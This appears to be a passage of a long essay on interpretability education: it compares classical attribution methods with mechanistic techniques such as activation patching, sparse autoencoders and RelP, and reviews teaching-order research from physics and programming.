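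Research on saliency maps offers a related warning but no direct precedent for this. Hooker and colleagues had shown that a network's output may change simply because a damaged image is unlike its training data. The successful patch in the toy network likewise sets h₂ to 2, a value it never takes in normal use. A student who knew the pixel experiments might think to check whether a patch produces unnatural activations, but would still need linear algebra that those experiments don't teach to work out how a disconnected direction and a dormant one combine.

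### Controls that researchers already had

Researchers had suitable controls long before 2025. According to Méloux and colleagues, studies in 2018 and 2019 found that probes could recover information from randomized representations with surprising accuracy. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang added a different safeguard, the control task. They assigned each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always belong to group 7, and trained a probe to predict the labels from a network's activations. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model of the time, were not very selective.

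Their control detects when a probe is powerful enough to learn the answer by itself, while a random network shows how much information was available without training. A careful study of probes would use both. These methods came from researchers who studied language models, and they require no knowledge of LIME, SHAP or saliency maps.

The best-known paper on sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), included a control with randomized weights. The Anthropic team trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. To test whether the features described the model or just the text, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single word or symbol, such as "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly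 arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the team couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone would explain.

According to an appendix, when a language model had to predict from a description where a feature would be active, the random network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's. This was because single-word features are easy to describe, an explanation that Heap and colleagues would later give as well. With single-word features excluded, the trained network's features scored higher.

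Bricken and colleagues also ran a second test without this weakness. They asked the language model to judge from the same description which words a feature makes the network more likely to output next. The autoencoder is not trained on these effects, so they can only come from the network. Median accuracy was 0.74 for features of the trained network and 0.5, or chance, for those of the random one. Human raters, who took these effects into account, also rated the trained network's features higher.

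The paper included the control, a warning about the automated score and a better test. Yet Heap and colleagues summarize it as finding that automated scores distinguished well between random and trained one-layer transformers. This is true of the scores for a feature's effects on the output, but the scores for its activity, which Heap and colleagues used, gave the opposite result.

Bricken and colleagues also avoided the mistake that Bolukbasi's group had described. They wrote that many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the strongest examples, and that their own earlier work had this weakness. So they drew examples from the whole range of activity, and one author rated 412 intervals of activity without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. In 2024, another group applied autoencoders to trained and random board-game networks and found that they extracted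 much more meaningful structure from the trained ones.

### Isolation, incentives and harder problems

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that people who had come to interpretability out of concern about AI risk were isolated from the wider field and were reinventing or renaming ideas others had already studied. Writing for safety researchers, he discussed attribution in particular and showed saliency maps that resemble an edge detector's output. He and his colleagues had also planted a Trojan in an image classifier and compared the maps from 16 attribution methods with the trigger's true position. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one nearly always did worse than a blank image. Casper conceded that a map need not cover the whole trigger to be informative. He thought the weak testing in attribution research was typical of interpretability in general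 and had parallels in safety research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the split supports the charge of isolation, since many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability knew little of earlier research on language models. They add that "mechanistic" has both a technical and a cultural meaning. A paper may get the label because it makes a causal claim about a network's internals, or because its authors belong to a certain community. A student who chooses readings by the cultural meaning can miss a 2019 paper on probes even if it contains exactly the method they need.

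The charge of overlooking earlier work fits some researchers better than others. One of the overlaps Casper had in mind was between superposition and older work on disentanglement, which tries to give each dimension of a network its own meaning. Bricken and colleagues discuss that literature and explain that disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition means there are more factors than dimensions. They also acknowledge that their decomposition is mathematically the same as a classic problem called dictionary learning.

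The corrective papers by Heap, Makelov and Méloux and their colleagues all cite Adebayo's saliency test. Korznikov and colleagues designed useful controls without citing the saliency literature. Their title echoes Adebayo's, but their references include neither that paper nor Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The idea of replacing part of a method with random numbers may have reached them through Heap and colleagues, whom they do cite. It is not an obscure idea, so they may also have thought of it themselves.

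The argument for teaching history concerns researchers who skipped the checks, but these citations come from researchers who ran them. A survey of papers that report automated scores without a random baseline, and of what their authors had read, would be much better evidence. Until then, ignorance remains a plausible explanation for why newcomers skip the checks. It is a poor explanation for the field's leading groups, since Nanda, for instance, is an author of the patching paper that cites Adebayo's test.

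Incentives probably explain more, because a random baseline can make a new autoencoder look worse and rarely makes a paper more exciting. Expense is a weak excuse for skipping the baseline on small models, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, though a frontier model would be far more expensive. But the case for incentives rests on general knowledge of how research works, with no direct evidence from the field. Bricken and colleagues are also a counterexample, because they had reason to want their method to succeed and still published a control that cast doubt on one of their scores.

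The difficulty of the problem seems to me the best explanation for the autoencoder case.

Randomizing a network should change its saliency map. The expected result for an autoencoder is much less clear, because a random network preserves real structure in the text, so some of the autoencoder's features should score well. Researchers also have no list of true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of success, found none that satisfied them, and trusted human judgment most. But people can rate only a few hundred examples, and later autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, so an automated score was the practical choice despite its known flaw. The patching illusion is an even harder case, and courses could not have taught it before researchers discovered it.

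This weakens the case for teaching saliency maps to prevent repeated mistakes. The warning that Heap and colleagues misreported was less than two years old and came from a famous paper on the method they were testing. A student who had studied Adebayo's experiments would have known to ask how a random network scores, but would have found the answer only by reading the appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity*. A lecturer could assign that appendix directly and ask students to explain why the random network scored higher.

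## Attribution mathematics that mechanistic interpretability still uses

Students may also need attribution because researchers who look for circuits still use its mathematics. They take gradients, choose baselines and divide credit much as the classical methods do, but they score components inside the network instead of pixels or words. Students would need to learn the classical methods first if they could not learn this mathematics any other way.

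### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Activation patching requires a separate model run for every component a researcher tests. Testing the connections between components, called edges, adds many more runs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 Small.

Attribution patching, a shortcut proposed by Neel Nanda, estimates all these effects together. Let M(a) be some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", as a function of one component's activation a. Everything else in the clean run stays fixed. If a* is the same component's activation on the corrupted prompt, patching measures M(a*) − M(a). Close to a, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

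M(a*) − M(a) ≈ (a* − a) · ∇M(a)

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

One forward pass on each prompt records a and a* for every component. A single backward pass then computes all the gradients, because it works back through every layer. Three passes therefore replace 32,491 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues call the formula "essentially identical" to a classical one that multiplies an input's gradient by its difference from a baseline, which here is the corrupted prompt.

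The approximation fails completely if a researcher measures how far the output has moved from the clean output. That distance is zero in the clean run and cannot go lower, so its gradient is zero and every component scores zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided such measures for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

### A saturated component

Sundararajan and colleagues criticized saliency maps using a function equivalent to f(a) = min(a, 1). Suppose a is an internal activation that equals 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true difference in output is f(3) − f(0) = 1.

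Attribution patching estimates 3 × 0 = 0 using the slope at the clean point and 3 × 1 = 3 using the slope at the corrupted point. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path between the two points. The slope is 1 for the third of the path nearest the corrupted point and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

A computer has to sample points along the path. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only one falls on the slope, so the estimate is 0.6. With ten points, it is 0.9.

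For a single activation, the exact average always gives the true difference because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change, which is the completeness property again. But using a separate path for every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often move many components along the path together. Completeness then guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of patching all of them. Each score is a share of that joint effect and, as with the AND and OR models, may differ from the effect of patching the component alone.

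### Turning scores into a circuit

An edge's score is the change in the upstream component's activation multiplied by the gradient at the downstream component's input. Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k. Across three tasks, this was better overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than an established method that patches edges one by one. However, the scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects, explaining only 27% of the variance in them on one small model.

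Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with the average of the gradients at five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. They tested each circuit by running the model on clean prompts while setting every edge outside the circuit to its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit is faithful, the model should still behave normally.

The improvement depended on the task. In subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning left nothing because so many components had lost their connection to the input. Averaging gradients fixed this. But when the task was to name the recipient of a gift, circuits from both versions levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.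 The averaged scores correlated better with the true effects but were not consistently closer to them.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied integrated gradients to sparse autoencoder features. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to expose a similar shortcut, but the circuit also identified features that a person could remove.

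Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that a straight path wastes samples on flat stretches, where the gradient is near zero. They bend the path to avoid these stretches and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods. Their diagnosis is doubtful, because flat stretches do not distort an exact average. Two thirds of the path in the example is flat, and the score is right only because the average includes that part. Sampling only the steep part and multiplying by the full distance would give 3 again. The bent path may still rank edges better, which is enough for choosing a circuit.

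### The size of the errors

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching misses important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the method's error to the part of the network after the patched component. They estimate the error from the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H describes how the gradient changes. Adding this term takes one extra backward pass. It can also be added in several smaller steps.

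The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
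| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run (about 25 GPU-days) |

The correction would not help with min(a, 1), because the function is flat at a = 3 and its gradient there is zero. On Pythia, a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

The errors that remain in the second and third rows are puzzling. Zhang and Wang computed integrated gradients separately for each attention component, so with enough steps the result should approach the true patching effect. Yet with about 40 backward passes per component, the error on Pythia was still 18.77%. Perhaps the estimate and the patch did not replace quite the same thing. A student who understands completeness would know that these errors need an explanation.

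### RelP and its debt to an older method

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015, a year before LIME. It starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each component's share among the components that fed it. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. In practice, it treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights, the divisor that normalises each layer's activations, and the factor by which a neuron's activation function scales its input.

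In the example, min(3, 1) is 3 multiplied by 1/3. Freezing the factor 1/3 gives a slope of 1/3 and an estimate of 3 × 1/3 = 1, without sampling a path. This estimate is correct because the corrupted activation is 0. If the corrupted activation were 2, the output would be 1 on both prompts and the true difference would be 0, but the frozen factor would give an estimate of (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3.

| Estimate, with a clean activation of 3 | Corrupted activation 0 | Corrupted activation 2 |
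|---|---|---|
| True difference | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen factor, as in RelP | 1 | 0.33 |

Another LRP rule, the "half rule", handles multiplication. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2 although the output is 1. The half rule halves each score to 0.5, which matches the Shapley values for the AND model.

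Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. RelP also requires users to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

### Circuits made of neurons

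Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because circuits of neurons seemed far too large. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement, but fewer than 100 autoencoder features to explain most of it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. First, they scored neurons inside each MLP layer, before the layer mixes their values into its output. This alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap with autoencoders and took one backward pass instead of ten. Keeping only about 200 neurons active preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and disabling them removed nearly all of it.

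Part of the earlier gap therefore came from where researchers measured the neurons and how they scored them. This matters to a safety researcher deciding whether to spend months on autoencoders. However, the result comes from a simple grammatical task, and better autoencoders might outperform neurons again.

RelP's advantage is also smaller for larger components. Arora and colleagues call it the best-performing method on a public benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, but its average error there was 0.08, the same as for attribution patching with plain gradients. The version with integrated gradients from Hanna and colleagues had a higher average error, 0.10. Someone who had learned only that integrated gradients fixes plain gradients would have expected it to do better.

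### Linear attribution in attribution graphs

Arora and colleagues explain that attribution graphs, including Anthropic's, rely on a replacement model. This model gives the same output as the network on the prompt under study, but replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target with respect to the source.

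In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so saturation cannot occur, and plain gradients and integrated gradients agree. The replacement model may, however, differ from the real network on other inputs. Frozen attention weights also cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

Arora and colleagues therefore checked their graphs on the original model. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general concept of a state did not change the top answer, so some of the graph's labels were better supported than others.

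### Apollo Research's case for integrated gradients

Apollo Research, in *Interpretability*, argues that integrated gradients is a principled way to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. It starts from four conditions:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores add up to the output (completeness).
- A feature that the output does not depend on scores zero.
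- The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.

These conditions allow many paths from the baseline to the real activation. Apollo Research adds a fifth condition, that scores should behave sensibly when a layer's coordinates are rotated, so an axis that points exactly along the activation should get all the credit. According to a proof sketch, only the straight path satisfies this condition. A full proof would be useful because earlier uniqueness claims for integrated gradients needed correcting.

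The fifth condition makes sense for a layer with no natural coordinates. It is less convincing for the neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, because the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons natural coordinates.

Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero is arbitrary, and averages are inconsistent across layers because passing a layer's average input through the layer does not generally give its average output. For example, suppose a layer computes min(a, 1), where a is 0 on half the data and 3 on the other half. The average input is 1.5, which gives an output of 1, but the average output is 0.5.

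One commenter rejected completeness, the requirement that attribution scores sum to a fixed total, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. In reply, someone argued that scores without a fixed total hardly count as attributions. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues supports the commenter's view for predicting the effect of a small change, but a fixed total is useful for dividing up the effect of a whole patch.

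Removing features is faster than integrated gradients for one pair of features, but slower for many pairs. For every pair between two layers of 1,000 features each, removal takes about a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with ten steps takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes.

### Prerequisites and their timing

Students of circuits need the gradient from classical attribution. They also need baselines when they choose a corrupted prompt, completeness when they check an estimate, and some understanding of divided credit when a method scores several components together. The AND and OR models are enough to teach divided credit.

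None of the circuit methods above uses LIME's regression or SHAP's software. The replacement model in an attribution graph resembles LIME's local surrogate, since both are linear approximations of a model near one input. But researchers build the replacement model from the network's own weights, and a lecturer can explain its limits without mentioning LIME.

Deeper knowledge of the older literature can still help people who invent methods. Rezaei Jafari had already published on LRP before running the initial experiments for RelP, partly with support from the MATS fellowship programme. Arora's group independently developed the same method at about the same time. Spending years on LRP as a specialist is also very different from spending two weeks on LIME and SHAP.

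Students need these ideas, but not necessarily first. Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, so students need to learn activation patching before they can understand what is being estimated. A teacher could then work through min(a, 1) on paper and have students compare estimated and real effects for every attention head in a small model. Input attribution may be a gentler start because it is easier to picture and requires no access to activations. But Hooker and colleagues warned that feature importance has no ground truth. With attribution patching, students can measure each estimate's error against the effect found by activation patching.

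## What experiments on teaching order in other subjects show

Students do not always learn ideas best in the order in which they build on one another, so the question needs to be tested in a trial. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which some students learned LIME and SHAP first and others started with activation patching, though a small classroom study would be easy to miss. The Edinburgh questionnaire and Northeastern University's study of learning outcomes each covered a single course. The nearest evidence comes from physics and programming, where lecturers have argued about teaching order for years, and from general research on how people learn from errors.

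### The Bohr model of the atom

Teachers disagree about whether Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom prepares students for quantum mechanics or gets in the way, which is close to the dispute about saliency maps. In Bohr's model, the electron circles the nucleus at one of several fixed distances. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 model replaced these orbits with a cloud of probability. Bohr's model is easy to draw and explains the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, but it is wrong in ways that physicists understand well.

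The Berlin physics educators Fischler and Lichtfeldt argued in 1992 that schools should avoid Bohr's model of the atom. They tried a new curriculum without it in 11 courses, compared these with 14 courses that followed a more standard curriculum, and reported on about 100 pupils from each group. When asked why atoms are stable, 68% of the pupils on the new curriculum referred to the uncertainty principle, against 7% of the others. Fischler and Lichtfeldt also judged that 67% of the first group and 2% of the second had changed their ideas to a satisfactory degree or completely.

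These are huge differences, but McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007), in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, point out that Fischler and Lichtfeldt describe neither the standard curriculum nor how they rated the change in pupils' ideas. The question about stability also favoured the new curriculum, which introduced the uncertainty principle early and taught the explanation the researchers were looking for. Fischler and Lichtfeldt's study shows that the new curriculum as a whole changed what pupils said about atoms, but leaving out Bohr was only one part of that curriculum.

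McKagan and colleagues wanted to compare a university course that included the Bohr model with one that didn't, but no lecturer at the University of Colorado agreed to leave it out. So they taught it in all four semesters of a course for engineering students and analysed 591 final exam answers. Students had to describe a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state, and the question didn't name any model.

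| Semester | How the course treated the models | Answers | Used Schrödinger's model | Used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | Little connection between them | 179 | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | The same | 175 | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007 | Explicit comparison | 90 and 147 | 76–80% | 13–16% |

The 72% is probably too high, because a follow-up question that semester hinted at Schrödinger's model. In the first two semesters, about five weeks of other material separated the early models from Schrödinger's, and many students seemed to treat his atom as another exercise with his equation. The lecturers then began to relate his model to the earlier ones and discuss why it was an improvement. Another lecturer took over at the same time, and students had more time for this question on the exam. But scores on 23 multiple-choice questions used in all four exams did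 not differ significantly, so the later students were probably not just better at physics.

McKagan and colleagues conclude that the Bohr model is not an obstacle to learning the quantum model. Their results show that most students can move beyond it in a good course. The results don't show that teaching it does no harm, because some students still described only Bohr's atom at the end, and without a group that skipped the model, we can't tell whether fewer would have done so. The evidence for comparing the models is stronger. The share of students who did not move beyond Bohr's model fell by almost half when the course compared the models properly, though the teaching order stayed the same. McKagan and colleagues later found two other courses that also contrasted the models, one for German pupils and one for Greek teachers. At the end, 77% of the pupils and 99% of the teachers drew a quantum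 atom.

Harvard's 2023 explainable-AI course also spent five weeks on other topics between teaching the pitfalls of attribution and teaching mechanistic interpretability. If its students were like those in Colorado, many would not have connected the two without help.

Even after the improvements, most of the Colorado students could describe each model but had trouble explaining why it was better than the one before. This is a reason to doubt that a survey of saliency maps will teach students why researchers started looking inside networks.

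The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, physicists have replaced Bohr's model as a theory, although they still use it for simple problems. LIME and SHAP serve a different purpose from circuit analysis and remain useful to an auditor who can only query a model. Second, physics students already know Bohr's orbits from school and popular culture. McKagan and colleagues argue that a lecturer has to confront such ideas because ignoring them doesn't work. That argument applies to a data scientist who has used SHAP for years, but not to a student who has never seen a saliency map.

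### Spin or wavefunctions first

Physicists have a second dispute about teaching order, in which both options start with current science. A wavefunctions-first course starts with a particle spread out in space, while a spins-first course starts with spin, a property of the electron that gives one of only two results when measured. *Quantum mechanics curriculum in the US* (2024) describes the choice as commonly debated.

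*Characterization of Upper-Level Undergraduate Quantum Mechanics Courses in the U.S.* (2025) compares the topics in 13 spins-first and 41 wavefunctions-first courses. Almost all the spins-first instructors cover the electron in a magnetic field, and 77% consider it important. About half of the wavefunctions-first instructors cover it, and 27% consider it important. The survey did not measure learning, so it does not show which order works better. But it illustrates that lecturers who choose a different order tend to choose different content too, which is a problem for any comparison of existing courses, including those on interpretability.

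### Objects or procedures first

Lecturers can teach programming in a procedural style, where a program is a series of steps, or an object-oriented style, where a program bundles data into "objects" with the operations that apply to them. Many universities moved from procedural to object-oriented programming, and some began to teach objects from the start. *From Procedures to Objects* (2008) attributes the move to wanting to please industry and prospective students, and finds practically no research showing that it helped anyone learn. Popularity is also one of the reasons Bueff and colleagues gave for teaching SHAP.

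Johnson and Moses's first study, in 2008, suggested that starting with objects was better, but its design was open to criticism. When they repeated it with a much better design, reported in *Objects-First Vs. Structures-First Approaches To 00 Programming Education* (2011), neither order did better. They did find signs that object-oriented programming is harder for novices, which may be a reason to teach it later even if the final results are the same. One null result cannot rule out a small difference, but the failure to reproduce the first result is a reason not to redesign a syllabus because one class did well.

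*The Effects of Objects-First and Objects-Late Methods on Achievements of OOP Learners* reports a significant difference between two groups in a graduate course with nearly identical content. However, the objects-first group used all the visual features of the programming software throughout, while the other group worked with text until the last lectures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of teaching order from the effect of the software.

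These studies are a closer match for interpretability than the Bohr model is, because programmers still use both styles and many learn both. They give no good reason to prefer either order. The main difference is that beginners in programming are struggling with their first language, whereas ARENA's participants can already code well and know some linear algebra.

### False friends between C and Java

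Learning one method can make it harder to learn another, which psychologists call negative transfer. In *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends*, Du, Schantong and Siegmund looked for this effect among students who had mostly learned the programming language C and were starting on Java. Some code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, if a program stores 10.5 in a variable meant for whole numbers, C cuts it to 10 and Java reports an error.

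In 2023, students who had not yet been taught any Java had to predict what short pieces of Java code would do. A year later, a new group took a similar test after a Java tutorial. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from students who knew C but not Python.

| What the code did | Expected effect of knowing C | 2023, no tutorial | 2024, after tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a step in a simple loop | Helps | 63% | 93% |
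| Used a variable outside the loop that created it | Helps | 16% | 14% |
| Stored 10.5 as a whole number | Misleads | 12% | 19% |
| Compared two separate objects with equal contents | Misleads | 5% | 7% |
| Assigned one object to another, then changed it | Misleads | 7% | 27% |
| Defined and used a simple class | Neither | 29% | 69% |

Du and colleagues conclude that students carried over false friends from C and that explicit teaching reduced the interference. The low scores in the three "misleads" rows fit this, but they are weak evidence that knowing C did any harm. In 2023, the few students with no programming background did about as badly on those questions, and the question about the variable outside its loop was almost as hard, even though knowing C should have helped with it. The tutorial also seems to have filled gaps better than it corrected false friends, since the score for classes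 rose by 40 points and the scores in the "misleads" rows rose by 2 to 20. The two years had different students and slightly different questions, and the groups were too small for Du and colleagues to rely on statistical tests.

Interpretability also has false friends, and one is the word "feature". In SHAP, features are known inputs, such as an applicant's salary, while the features of a sparse autoencoder have names that somebody guessed. A student who moves from SHAP to sparse autoencoders could easily trust a guessed name as much as a column heading in a dataset. This risk favours teaching mechanistic methods first, but only slightly, because students taught in that order could also confuse the two meanings, and a lecturer can explain the difference in a minute.

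The greater worry about teaching SHAP first is that students will keep using it when a better method is available. The Java test did not measure this, because students read code and had no choice of method. A closer test would be to give students a problem that activation patching solves easily and record which tool they try first.

### Problems before explanations

In "productive failure", students try to solve a problem before being taught how. They usually fail or find only part of the answer, and then the teacher explains the solution. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a significant, moderate advantage for this order over teaching first and then setting problems.

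*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between students who received guidance during the initial problem and those who did not. The estimated difference was 0.08 standard deviations in favour of guidance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 against it to 0.20 in favour. So an interpretability lecturer could probably give hints without making the exercise less effective.

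The method has also been tried, less rigorously, in a university course. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich, students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and roughly 60% did. The course's average pass rate had previously been 55%. The success rate among students who did the problems was "20 percent higher", which could mean 66% or 75%. But these students had volunteered for extra work, so they would probably have done better than average anyway.

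Productive failure changes the order of two activities within a single topic, so that students attempt a problem before they are taught the solution. This research therefore doesn't support teaching LIME and SHAP first so that students can fail with them and then move on to circuits. A lecture on SHAP already gives students a finished method, and circuits don't solve the problem that SHAP was meant to solve.

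The research does support giving students a problem before the explanation, in either family of methods. For example, before explaining necessary and sufficient causes, a lecturer could ask students to score the importance of the two inputs of the OR model, or of two network components connected in the same way. Most would probably remove one at a time, get zero for both, and want to know why.

### Stating the mistake and correcting it

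A course that taught only attribution's failures would warn students about methods they had never relied on. Research on refutation texts gives some idea of whether such warnings work. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct view, while an ordinary text gives only the correct information.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on measures of accurate beliefs than readers of ordinary texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of the comparison group. Inaccurate beliefs fell by 0.38 standard deviations. Danielson and colleagues found little evidence of publication bias.

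They also examined 26 factors that might change the effect, including the subject and the readers' level of education, and none made a clear difference. This is some reassurance that results from school pupils could extend to older students. But the results for accurate beliefs varied a good deal, and they could not explain why. If the estimated spread between studies is accurate, true effects near zero would not be unusual.

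This research has several limits as evidence for a course on interpretability. The texts mostly corrected particular beliefs about science. Danielson and colleagues, who excluded studies with interactive instruction, note that deeply rooted ideas may need longer, more interactive teaching. Most of the research also did not test practical skills. A student may correctly answer that a convincing saliency map can be unfaithful and still forget to run the randomization test a month later.

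Refutations are also written for readers who hold the misconception or will soon meet it. For other readers, a refutation might introduce the mistake it was meant to correct, though Danielson and colleagues describe such backfire effects as rare and small. For students who have never used a saliency map, the warning would serve to prevent a mistake rather than correct one. A lecturer could make it immediately useful by choosing a mistake students are likely to make soon, such as trusting a sparse autoencoder because its features have sensible descriptions.

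One theory is that refutation texts work because readers hold the wrong idea and the right one in mind together and can compare them. If so, a warning should come close to the method it concerns, which counts against saving the problems with SHAP for the last lecture. The theory also fits the results from Colorado, where the comparison was missing when the models were taught weeks apart. Neither finding requires the older method to come first, since a lecturer can make the comparison in either order.

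### Testing order and comparison separately

A trial could separate the effect of order from the effect of comparison by dividing students into four groups. Two groups would learn classical methods first, and two would learn mechanistic methods first. In each pair, one group would also compare the methods explicitly, for instance by running the randomization test on a saliency map and on a sparse autoencoder in the same class, while the other would spend that time on further practice. After learning both kinds of method, all four groups would try to spot false explanations of a language model. If comparison matters more than order, the two groups that compared the methods should do best, whichever kind they learned first.

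Nobody seems to have run such a trial, perhaps partly because it would need so many students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 230 students. That is enough to test both order and comparison, since each test uses all four groups, but detecting an interaction between them would take many more. ARENA has room for about 30 students per run, so the trial would take eight runs. Researchers would also have to assign students individually, because if each class followed a single order, differences between teachers could be mistaken for effects of the order.
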